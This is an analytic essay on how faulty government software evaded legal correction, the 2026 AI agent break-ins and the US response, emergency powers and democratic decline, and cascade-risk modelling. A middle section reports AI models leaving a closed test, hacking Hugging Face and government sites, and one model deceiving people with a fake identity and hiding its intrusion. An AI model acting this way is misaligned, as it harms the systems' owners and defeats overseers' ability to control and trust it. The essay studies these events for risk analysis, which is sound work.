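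The plaintiffs succeeded because they challenged SyRI as a whole, which meant they did not have to find someone it had wrongly flagged and explain how the error happened. The European Convention on Human Rights requires a government to justify an intrusion into private life, so the government's secrecy about SyRI weakened its case, whereas secrecy had helped the prosecution in the Horizon trials.

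SyRI was also easier for a court to stop, because it was small and ending it did not require the government to refund hundreds of thousands of people. The childcare affair was already a scandal by then, which may have made judges more alert. The ruling also had limited effect, since the Dutch parliament approved a broader data-sharing law in 2024 that critics call "Super SyRI". Still, Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had good reason to welcome the judgment as one of the first of its kind anywhere (Scoop, *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*, 2020).

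### Proof, secrecy and the cost of admitting a mistake

The four cases differ most clearly in who had to prove what.

| Case | What had to be proved, and by whom | Who held the key information |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The claimant had to prove her income in each fortnight | Past employers and banks, while the government held the rulings against averaging |
| Childcare benefits | The parent had to prove that she had paid every required cost | The tax authority, which knew why it suspected her |
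| Horizon | The subpostmaster had to produce evidence of a software fault | The Post Office and Fujitsu |
| SyRI | The state had to justify the system | The state |

Secrecy mattered more than technical complexity. Income averaging was simple arithmetic, but it lasted four years because the government kept its legal advice secret and the tribunal did not publish its rulings. The worry about authority that cannot be audited therefore applies even to systems that are easy to explain.

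In each scandal somebody inside the institution saw the problem early. Australia's government lawyers wrote their advice in 2014, and Clarke warned the Post Office in 2013. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, concluded in 2017 that it had wronged parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her memo. Such reluctance is understandable, because cancelling one woman's $5,850 debt costs a department almost nothing, while admitting that the method is unlawful costs it more than a billion dollars and might end some careers. A department that quietly loses individual cases can postpone the larger payout for years.

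These incentives would be the same if the faulty system were an AI model. Comparable cases therefore show that a faulty government system can lead to years of failed legal correction. There is no similar evidence that courts would then lose the power to restrain a government. The tribunal's private rulings and the Dutch judges' strictness were weaknesses that predated the software. The state obeyed once a court with enough authority and evidence ruled against it.

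AI could make several parts of this harder. The English presumption depends on a distinction between computers that work properly and computers that don't. But a face-matching system that is wrong in one search out of a hundred can pick out an innocent person while working as its developers intended. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British academic project on AI in criminal justice, argues that neither the presumption nor the old section 69 suits evidence of this kind. A court would need to know how often the system is wrong about people like the defendant, even when it is working properly.

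Victims of AI errors may also find it harder to combine their cases. Robodebt made the same mistake for everyone, so one woman's case settled the law for hundreds of thousands. If an AI system assessed each claimant's whole file, it might misread a payslip in one case and invent a job in the next, and a ruling on the first error would do little to resolve the second. Claimants would then have to challenge the system itself, as the SyRI plaintiffs did. They might also struggle to reconstruct what happened. Fraser could rely on Fujitsu's records of known errors going back many years, but an agency may have replaced its AI model several times before a case reaches court. Even the same model can give different answers to the same question.

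Other differences favour the victims. Horizon's prosecutors benefited from a widespread belief that computers don't make arithmetic mistakes, while most judges now know that AI systems make things up. AI could also read the 13,000 tribunal decisions that the Australian appeals branch could not, and report within a day that members kept rejecting the same method. A department that didn't want to know this could choose not to check, so the tool would be more useful to an ombudsman or a legal aid office, but only if the tribunal let them see its decisions.

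## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the government response

The software behind Robodebt and Horizon harmed many thousands of people, but it ran only where its operators had installed it. In July 2026, AI models got out of one company's test and into another company's systems, and the US government had to decide how to respond. Several theories depend on AI failures leading governments to take more power, and the US response offers a test of that link. Rozenshtein, for instance, expects AI-assisted attacks to give presidents a constant supply of emergencies.

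### Break-ins during tests

In late July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for data that would help them complete the test. OpenAI called the break-in the first known cyberattack by an AI acting on its own, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026).

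Anthropic soon reported three break-ins by its models during tests, none of which the victims had noticed. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had deceived people with a fake identity, entered a system without permission and tried to hide what it had done. The institute also disclosed a separate hack by an OpenAI model, and a day later Meta reported a break-in by one of its own models. The models in these later cases already had internet access, sometimes by mistake, so only the Hugging Face incident began with an escape from a closed test.

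Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety asked how a rural hospital or a power grid could defend itself if Hugging Face could not. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, was also concerned, but pointed out that the models were pursuing goals people had given them, through holes people had left in the test environment. Some analysts added that the testers had deliberately removed safeguards. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a model in ordinary use would break into something, though they still raise concern about what a model can do once its safeguards fail.

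The incidents also do not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, since the developers apparently had little difficulty stopping their models. They look more like malfunctions in which models crossed a boundary.

In late September, Nextgov, a news site on US government technology, reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. The data access may have been less serious than it sounds, because both agencies publish large datasets that anyone can download. On 1 October, Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) described failed attempts to hack government sites in both countries.

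The evidence of who was responsible is much stronger for the Hugging Face break-in than for the attempts on US and Canadian government sites. OpenAI admitted the break-in, and companies have little reason to confess to attacks that their models did not carry out. Researchers could not say with confidence who was behind the attempts on the government sites, although the evidence pointed to agents from Google and OpenAI. Even a firm match to a company's model would not show whether the agent was acting on its own or on a user's instructions.

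None of the named targets was a court or an election office, so any effect on checks on power would have to come through the government's response.

### An order that came before the breach

Fear of what AI models could do moved the government to act before any widely known failure. President Trump signed his main order on AI security on 2 June, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the postponed order was partly inspired by the release of an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public.

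The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. One clause bars reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or approval. A source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that some people involved had wanted the review to be mandatory, but that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, secured a voluntary one with a shorter testing period.

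A voluntary system can still put pressure on companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned its clients that the review periods and the group of trusted partners could become expectations that companies would in practice have to meet. A developer could ask a judge whether the law allowed compulsory review, but a company that gives in to informal pressure has no formal order to challenge. Disputes under a voluntary framework with a classified threshold may therefore never reach a court.

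### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in response to the incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

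The companies agreed that developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of control: monitoring of the models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. They also agreed to keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connected this clause to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The clause is the best evidence that the failures shaped what the government did.

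The accord creates no legal requirement, though it allows that a law might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. An outside auditor can find problems, but the accord gives nobody the power to punish a company that ignores the findings.

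The executive order that Trump signed that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It has less to do with safety than its title suggests. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the legal definition stayed the same and that existing rules and contracts were exempt. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The new definition could eventually matter more than the name, because a broader one would bring more systems under every law that uses it, but only Congress can change the statutory definition.

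### Investigators, bills and emergency powers

In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation had begun in the summer, and the commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC made these demands under its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company refuses to comply, the commission has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

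Members of Congress proposed much stronger measures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. It has not become law. A rival draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress became public in October. It would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought the draft too weak, but it would have prevented the president from stopping a model without a judge's approval.

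| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal authority | What it compels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order on model review | The president's general authority | Federal agencies must act, but developers may decline |
| Summer to October | FTC investigation | Existing consumer protection law | Companies must supply documents and testimony |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would need to pass Congress | Nothing yet |
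| 29 September | Order renaming AI | The president's general authority | Agencies must change their wording |
| 29 September | Industry accord | None, because it is a voluntary agreement | Nothing |

None of these measures used an emergency power. A US president who wants such powers normally declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The declaration lets the president use special powers in other laws, including one that allows the president to block financial transactions with foreigners. The June order cites neither law. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the acts it lists were already crimes.

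In 2023, before any such break-ins, Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on their largest training projects. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. After the incidents in 2026, he asked for cooperation that Biden's order had partly required.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The government did use strong powers against an AI company in 2026, but in a contract dispute. Anthropic had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, directed it to include a term allowing "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief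 executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. The label also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, so it costs Anthropic much more than losing one customer's contract would.

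The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, which Anthropic had to challenge in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company on one of them. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI, which is unconstitutional retaliation for speech. A government may drop a supplier whose product doesn't suit it, but on this reasoning it may not label the supplier a danger because of what the supplier has said.

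The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That designation rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work that the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A model's developer decides how it behaves, and a military that relies on the model can't easily check whether an update has made it refuse certain tasks. This fear is similar to the one about secret loyalties, except that Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

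On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not give the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

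Most of the disagreement is about whether a supplier that openly refuses some uses poses the kind of danger the 2018 law was written to address. The Pentagon has a serious argument about accountability. A company that decides which lawful operations an army may carry out holds unelected power, and voters cannot remove Anthropic's board as they can a president who misuses weapons. Anthropic's supporters can answer that "lawful" is a weak limit when the executive's own lawyers interpret the law. If the government can shut a company out of defence work for keeping restrictions, fewer companies will keep them. Davidson had predicted that AI companies would be in a weak position to refuse a government that demanded models without safeguards. Anthropic did refuse, but its competitors will have noticed the consequences.

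As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it probably would, because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

The litigation has been a slow check. The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 2 September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, many offices and contractors will already have moved to other models and may not return. The San Francisco ruling also provides little evidence about whether the Pentagon obeys courts, because the surviving designation gives the Pentagon a separate legal basis for keeping Claude out while complying with that ruling.

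### One country and no mass harm

The incidents of 2026 led to a voluntary accord and, it seems, prompted at least part of an investigation under existing law. These responses are the observed part of the link between AI failures and weaker checks on power. The next step would be for a president to use an AI failure to claim powers that courts or legislatures can't easily take back, and that did not happen in the months that followed.

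A single case in which the government took no new powers is weak evidence about what would happen after the next failure. Even if governments took new powers after half of all serious AI failures, there would be a 50% chance that they took none after any one failure. The July and August disclosures count as one case because the government responded to them together.

The size of the harm matters more. The break-ins embarrassed companies and took up their time, but they caused no known deaths, blackouts or bank failures, and most people would not have noticed them without the news. A president who declared an emergency over them would have had to explain to the public why they were an emergency. No AI failure has yet cut off a city's electricity for a week, so the best evidence of how a government would respond comes from what governments have done after other kinds of disasters and attacks.

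This government also had reasons to hold back. Trump treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy and dislikes rules that might slow the industry. An administration that distrusted AI companies or wanted to control them might have done more with the same incidents. Some consequences may also come later, if the next Congress passes a law or a voluntary review gradually becomes mandatory.

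The Anthropic dispute makes it harder to test whether AI failures lead the executive to take more power. The Pentagon made its designation of Anthropic in March, four months before the Hugging Face break-in, so it extended its power over an AI company without an AI failure to justify it. Military demand for AI was a sufficient motive. If a larger accident happens and the executive then takes control of AI developers, analysts will have to work out how much of that control it was already seeking.

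## Emergencies and democratic decline across countries

The US government responded to the AI break-ins of 2026 without using emergency powers, which a government has only during a declared crisis. In many of the feared chains of events, a worse AI failure leads a government to use these powers and then keep them. Governments have declared hundreds of emergencies over wars, terrorist attacks, earthquakes and epidemics, so researchers can at least count how often democracy declined during those emergencies.

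### How a US president declares an emergency

In many countries the constitution lets the head of state suspend some rights during an emergency. The US constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so most come from Congress. The National Emergencies Act doesn't define "emergency", and it lets the president alone decide whether one exists. Declaring an emergency gives the president special powers under 137 provisions of other laws, according to Goitein in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Some of these let the president take over or shut down communications facilities, control domestic transport, or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. A few other laws don't require a declaration, such as the Insurrection Act, which allows the president to use the army against civil unrest.

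If AI agents disabled a payments network for a week and investigators suspected a foreign state, the president could declare an emergency the same day, freeze the suspects' assets and take control of some communications networks. But the president could not postpone an election, because Congress sets the date by law and no emergency power lets the president change it.

A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents often do. The oldest one still in force dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but if the president vetoes the resolution, overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. In 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both houses voted twice to end it, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him.

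A bill called the ARTICLE ONE Act would have reversed this by ending any emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Committees in both houses backed the bill in 2024 with only one vote against, but nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress by May 2026, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026).

When courts review what a president does under an emergency, they mostly ask whether the law the president cites grants the power, and avoid asking whether the emergency is real. In 2023 the Supreme Court blocked Joe Biden's plan to cancel student debt because the emergency law behind it allowed only smaller changes to loans. The court later ruled that another emergency law did not let Trump impose worldwide tariffs, but it did not overturn his declaration that trade deficits were an emergency. By then, importers had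 been paying the tariffs for months. As the Americans for Prosperity Foundation points out, a president loses little by trying, since declarations take effect at once and courts are slow.

For decades presidents showed some restraint. Goitein finds that before 2019 they declared only five national emergencies under the act for purposes other than economic sanctions, all after sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Counting emergencies of all kinds, including those for sanctions, Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term, while Biden declared 11 in four years.

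### Democracies under a state of emergency

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, tested whether democracies are more likely to decline during a state of emergency. They studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, using scores from V-Dem, a research institute that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. They found that decline was 59 percent more likely during an emergency. A revised edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 percent. The large gap between the two versions suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on how researchers set up the analysis.

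Both figures describe an increase in a small risk. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) counted 96 declines that began during 4,374 years of democratic government across all countries since 1900, or about 2.2 percent a year. A 75 percent increase during an emergency would raise the risk to about 3.8 percent a year. If the emergencies caused the whole difference, they would add roughly one decline for every 60 years that democracies spent under emergency rule.

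Emergencies may not cause the democratic decline that accompanies them. A leader who is already weakening the courts has more reason to declare an emergency than one who isn't, so emergencies and decline would occur together even if emergencies did no harm. Suppose 20 of 100 democracies have leaders who want to escape checks on their power. These countries are under emergency rule half the time and have a 10 percent chance of decline each year, with or without an emergency. The other 80 are under emergency rule a tenth of the time and have a 1 percent chance of decline each year. The average risk is then 6 percent in years with an emergency and about 2 percent in years without one. Emergencies appear to nearly triple the risk, even though they have no effect on it in this example.

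Lührmann and Rooney recognised the problem and compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. They allowed for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality, but a leader's intentions are much harder to measure.

Their main example fits both interpretations. *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), their article for Good Authority, describes Turkey after the failed coup of 2016. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. It probably could not have done all this so quickly under ordinary law. But it had already gained control over the appointment of judges, so the decline had started well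 before the emergency.

Counting emergency declarations also misses leaders who gain similar powers without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government under Narendra Modi has used so many presidential orders that they amount to undeclared rule by decree.

### Disasters, terrorism and the pandemic

Natural disasters offer a fairer test, because a government can't cause an earthquake to get more power. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, compared what happened after disasters in countries with different emergency rules. They found that more people died where a declaration gave the executive more power, even after accounting for how many people the disaster affected. If governments used the extra powers to save lives, one would expect fewer deaths. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to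 increase their power. Basic rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. However, countries that write permissive emergency rules may differ from others in ways that also affect how they handle disasters, so some doubt remains about the effect of the rules themselves.

Most governments stay within their own rules during emergencies. *State of Emergency*, a 2024 book that analyses emergencies using economics, classes 115 of 853 declarations, or 13 percent, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, broke the rules during it or kept it going too long. The book also finds that unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

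*State of Emergency* finds that more terrorist attacks make a government more likely to declare an emergency. Its chapter on terrorism covers 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and the members of the Organization of Islamic Countries. Once a government has declared an emergency, repression generally increases substantially. The book also reports that governments declare fewer emergencies in election years, perhaps because voters dislike them. If so, elections restrain the use of emergency powers as long as leaders expect to face the voters.

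*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracy more through the growth of a repressive state apparatus and a populist politics hostile to opposition than through emergency powers. A surveillance agency created after an attack still has its staff and computers after the emergency powers expire. The essay also notes that little theory or evidence supports politicians' frequent claim that terrorism endangers democracy.

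Almost every government faced the Covid-19 pandemic at about the same time, and about half of them declared a state of emergency in the first half of 2020. On 30 March, Hungary's parliament gave Viktor Orbán the power to rule by decree with no end date. In an early brief, *Pandemic Backsliding*, V-Dem rated 48 countries as at high risk of democratic decline.

That was a forecast, and the outcome was better than many people had feared. In its annual report on 2020, V-Dem concluded that most democracies had acted responsibly. It counted nine with major violations of international standards and 23 with moderate ones. Governments closed schools, borders and courtrooms, and most later reopened them. A severe crisis with broad emergency powers therefore doesn't usually end democracy, at least when voters can see that the danger has faded.

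*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, although autocracies had broken their constitutions more often in earlier emergencies. Stronger rule of law was also associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. This may be partly because independent judges are more likely to find that a government broke the rules. Permissive emergency provisions also raised the risk, even though they allow governments to do more lawfully.

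### How often declining democracies break down and recover

Boese and colleagues count a decline when a country's score for electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.1 over several years. Democracies rarely enter such a decline, but most of those that do break down, meaning they stop being democracies. Of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019, 65 (77 percent) ended in breakdown. V-Dem's 2025 brief *U-turns* reports a higher rate since 1994, with 41 breakdowns in 49 cases (84 percent).

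Lührmann and Rooney reported that 86 percent of democracies collapsed when a serious decline coincided with an emergency. This is not strong evidence that emergencies make collapse more likely, because the figures above show that most declining democracies break down anyway. The studies use different samples, so the small gap between 86 percent and the general rate may mean nothing.

Later research on reversals seems much more encouraging. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, found that in 98 of 204 finished declines between 1900 and 2022, a substantial democratic improvement began within five years of the decline's end. Since the mid-1990s, this has happened in 32 of 46 cases, or about 70 percent.

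The two sets of figures are compatible because they measure different outcomes. Boese and colleagues ask whether a democracy survived without a breakdown. Nord and colleagues ask whether a decline was followed by improvement, and they include declines in countries that were already autocracies. Of the 44 turnarounds that began in democracies, 39 went through a breakdown first. India is an example of a short reversal. Indira Gandhi's government ruled under a state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, then held an election and lost.

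| Source | Which declines | What counts as success | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | In democracies, 1900–2019 | Democracy never broke down | 19 of 84 (23%) |
| V-Dem | In democracies, 1994–2023 | Democracy never broke down | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| V-Dem | Democracies that broke down, 1994–2023 | Democracy soon returned | 54% |
| Nord and colleagues | In all countries, 1900–2022 | Substantial improvement within five years | 98 of 204 (48%) |

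About 16 of every 100 democracies that go through a decline avoid a breakdown, according to a rough estimate that combines V-Dem's figures since 1994. Of the 84 that break down, about 45 recover and about 39 remain autocracies for much longer. The estimate is uncertain because many recent declines are still under way.

Democracies that recovered successfully stopped and reversed their decline within about five years of its start, or roughly one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, V-Dem finds no democracy that returned to its earlier level after declining for more than ten years. A court that takes six years to rule against an emergency may therefore rule too late.

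Nearly 90 percent of the countries that returned to democracy in this way since 1994 failed to hold their regained level for five years. V-Dem's 2025 brief gave Zambia as an example of a recovery, but in the institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord and colleagues use the country to show how fragile recoveries can be. Some repressive laws remain in place, and officials appointed by the old government keep their jobs.

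Courts stand out among the factors linked to democratic survival. Boese and colleagues found that democracies were less likely to start declining, and less likely to break down once they had, if their judges were independent and their governments obeyed them. They found no similar pattern for legislatures. One possible reason is that an elected leader who dismantles democracy often controls a majority in parliament, while judges usually outlast a single government.

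This doesn't prove that courts save democracies. Countries with strong courts may also have a free press or parties that respect the rules, and a leader who fails to capture the courts may simply be weak. Boese and colleagues used each country's scores from the year before, so that damage to the courts during a breakdown would not distort the result. But a decline can last for years, so the previous year's scores may already reflect damage to the courts. The researchers make no firm causal claims and had few breakdowns to study.

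Weak courts also make several steps toward democratic decline more likely at once. A government that controls its judges can declare an emergency with little justification, misuse the emergency powers and extend them, without the courts stopping it at any step. An analyst who gave each step its average probability across all countries would therefore underestimate the danger in countries with weak courts and overestimate it in countries with strong ones.

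### An emergency that needs only a claim

The president alone decides whether an emergency exists, so the event behind it doesn't have to be real. After Trump lost the 2020 election, one of his lawyers urged him to seize voting machines under an emergency law on foreign threats. According to Goitein, Trump seriously considered it but didn't do it. The law lets the president seize property only if it belongs to a foreign enemy, and only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack.

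A similar idea returned before the 2026 midterms. On 26 February, ABC News' *Pro-Trump attorneys push executive order that would give Trump sweeping power* (2026) reported that a group of lawyers and activists was circulating a 17-page draft executive order. The draft would have declared a national emergency over alleged Chinese interference in the 2020 election, banned postal voting, and required voter identification and hand-counted ballots. ABC noted that there was no evidence of the alleged interference. Several sources told ABC that Trump had reviewed the draft.

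Arnsdorf also covered the story in the *Washington Post* article *Trump, seeking executive power over elections, is urged to declare emergency*, reporting that the activists said they were coordinating with the White House, which declined to elaborate on Trump's plans. Trump denied the reported plan, as his critics Medish and McCleary (2026) acknowledge in *It's the Power, Stupid*. But Lawfare reported that he had publicly promised an executive order on voting that would rest on "Legal Arguments not yet articulated or vetted".

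The reporting establishes that the draft existed and that its supporters wanted Trump to sign it, but not that he intended to. Democracy Docket's *Read a draft of the emergency executive order* published a version dated 12 April 2025. The activists' proposal was therefore ten months old, and the event they blamed for the emergency had happened more than four years before they wrote it. They seem to have decided which powers they wanted before looking for a crisis to justify them.

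Concern about emergency powers continued through the autumn. On 16 October, *Trump Can't Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections* (Morales-Doyle, 2026) explained that a president has no legal authority, even in an emergency, to seize voting machines or send troops to polling places. Advocates quoted in *Could Trump take over voting by declaring a 'national emergency'?* (Cohen, 2026) feared that even a blatantly unconstitutional order could suppress voting. For example, if a president banned postal ballots ten days before an election and a judge restored them five days later, some voters would already have given up or missed the deadline. The midterms went ahead, and the president's party did badly.

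The draft didn't depend on AI, but a future one could. A president might claim that foreign AI agents had altered the voter rolls, and investigators might not be able to disprove this before the vote. Real AI incidents would make the claim easier to believe. An analyst who multiplies the chance of a real AI attack by the chance of an emergency would miss this route, because it doesn't require a real attack.

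### From past emergencies to AI disasters

No government has yet declared an emergency over a disaster caused by advanced AI, so there is no direct data on what would follow. In comparable cases such as Turkey, a crisis has led to emergency powers and then to weakened courts or elections. How relevant those cases are depends on what kind of crisis an AI disaster would resemble.

An accident, such as a faulty model that shuts down a region's hospitals, would be closest to a natural disaster, after which unlawful emergencies have been less common. An attack attributed to a foreign state or a domestic group would be closer to terrorism or political turmoil. In the first weeks, it might be unclear whether the cause was an accident or an attack, as with the attempted hacks of government sites in 2026. A government that wants more power could choose the explanation that justifies taking it.

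AI emergencies might also be harder to end. People can see floodwater recede, and infection and death counts gave them a rough way to judge whether the pandemic was over. If someone has copied a dangerous model to unknown computers, no comparable measure shows that the danger has passed. Pandemic rules mostly restricted movement and gatherings, but a government responding to an AI disaster would probably want control over data centres, communications networks and the most capable models. It could later use that control to watch or outargue its opponents. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers this kind of lasting state apparatus more dangerous than the emergency itself.

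The old data also come from governments that needed people to cooperate, as Indira Gandhi needed police officers and censors. If AI replaces such people, as Davidson and his colleagues fear, democracies may recover less often than they did in the past 30 years.

In some ways, AI disasters could be less dangerous to democracy than other emergencies. A government that had to switch off its own AI systems after a failure would lose some of its ability to monitor people. Voters who blamed the government for relying on a faulty system might also be less willing to trust it with more power.

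For a moderate AI disaster in an average democracy, the cross-national figures suggest a starting estimate of about a 2 to 4 percent risk of decline for each year of emergency, to be adjusted for the strength of the courts. The figures are of very little use for estimating the risk from a catastrophe larger than any in the data, such as a month without electricity across a continent.

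## How analysts draw and calculate a cascade

The cross-national figures give a rough probability for one step, from an emergency to democratic decline. A cascade, in which each failure helps set off the next, has several steps, and most of them have no comparable record. Analysts therefore begin by drawing the events that would have to happen and the safeguards that could stop them. Only some go on to add numbers. They borrow most of their methods from engineering, and these fit imperfectly because judges and voters, unlike valves, react to the news that something else has failed.

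### Pathways and safeguards

The simplest drawing is a pathway model, a line of steps from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to the harm itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) has one for each of six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. Each model has a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy.

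A pathway model helps people decide where to intervene. Capable AI is mostly desirable, so Chin expects that much of the work against gradual loss of control would have to come later in the pathway, for instance by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. The faulty voter roll offers more points to intervene. The hazard is a matching tool that can edit the roll, the event is that it deletes living voters, and the consequence is that they can't vote. An election office could refuse the tool permission to edit, publish the deletions a month before polling day, or let people whose names are missing cast provisional ballots.

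Chin gives one scenario for each risk and assigns no probabilities, so readers can't use the models to judge which pathway deserves the most attention. The scheme also fits some risks badly. For conflict between states, the hazard is an unstable international situation, and almost any event could start a war. Emergency powers raise the same difficulty, since the activists who drafted an emergency order on US elections used an alleged event from years earlier. Guarding against a particular trigger would have achieved little.

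Failure-mode analysis focuses more on why safeguards fail. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply it to human extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human influence, which are far worse than the weakening of courts or elections. In one of their sequences, developers fail to align a system, testers miss the problem, containment and governance fail, nobody intervenes in time, and society can't recover. They insist that each step from one failure to the next needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that a failure can spread from one network to another does little to show whether people could repair the damage afterwards.

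Engineers often score each failure by how likely it is and how easily someone would detect it. Sienicki and Sienicki don't assign scores or estimate probabilities. Their most useful warning for the study of courts and elections is that several safeguards may share one weakness. For example, court staff might check a faulty voter roll with a tool built on the same model that made the mistake.

### Event trees and fault trees

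An event tree starts with one event and branches forward at each point where more than one outcome is possible. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends working in both directions, since each can reveal pathways that the other misses.

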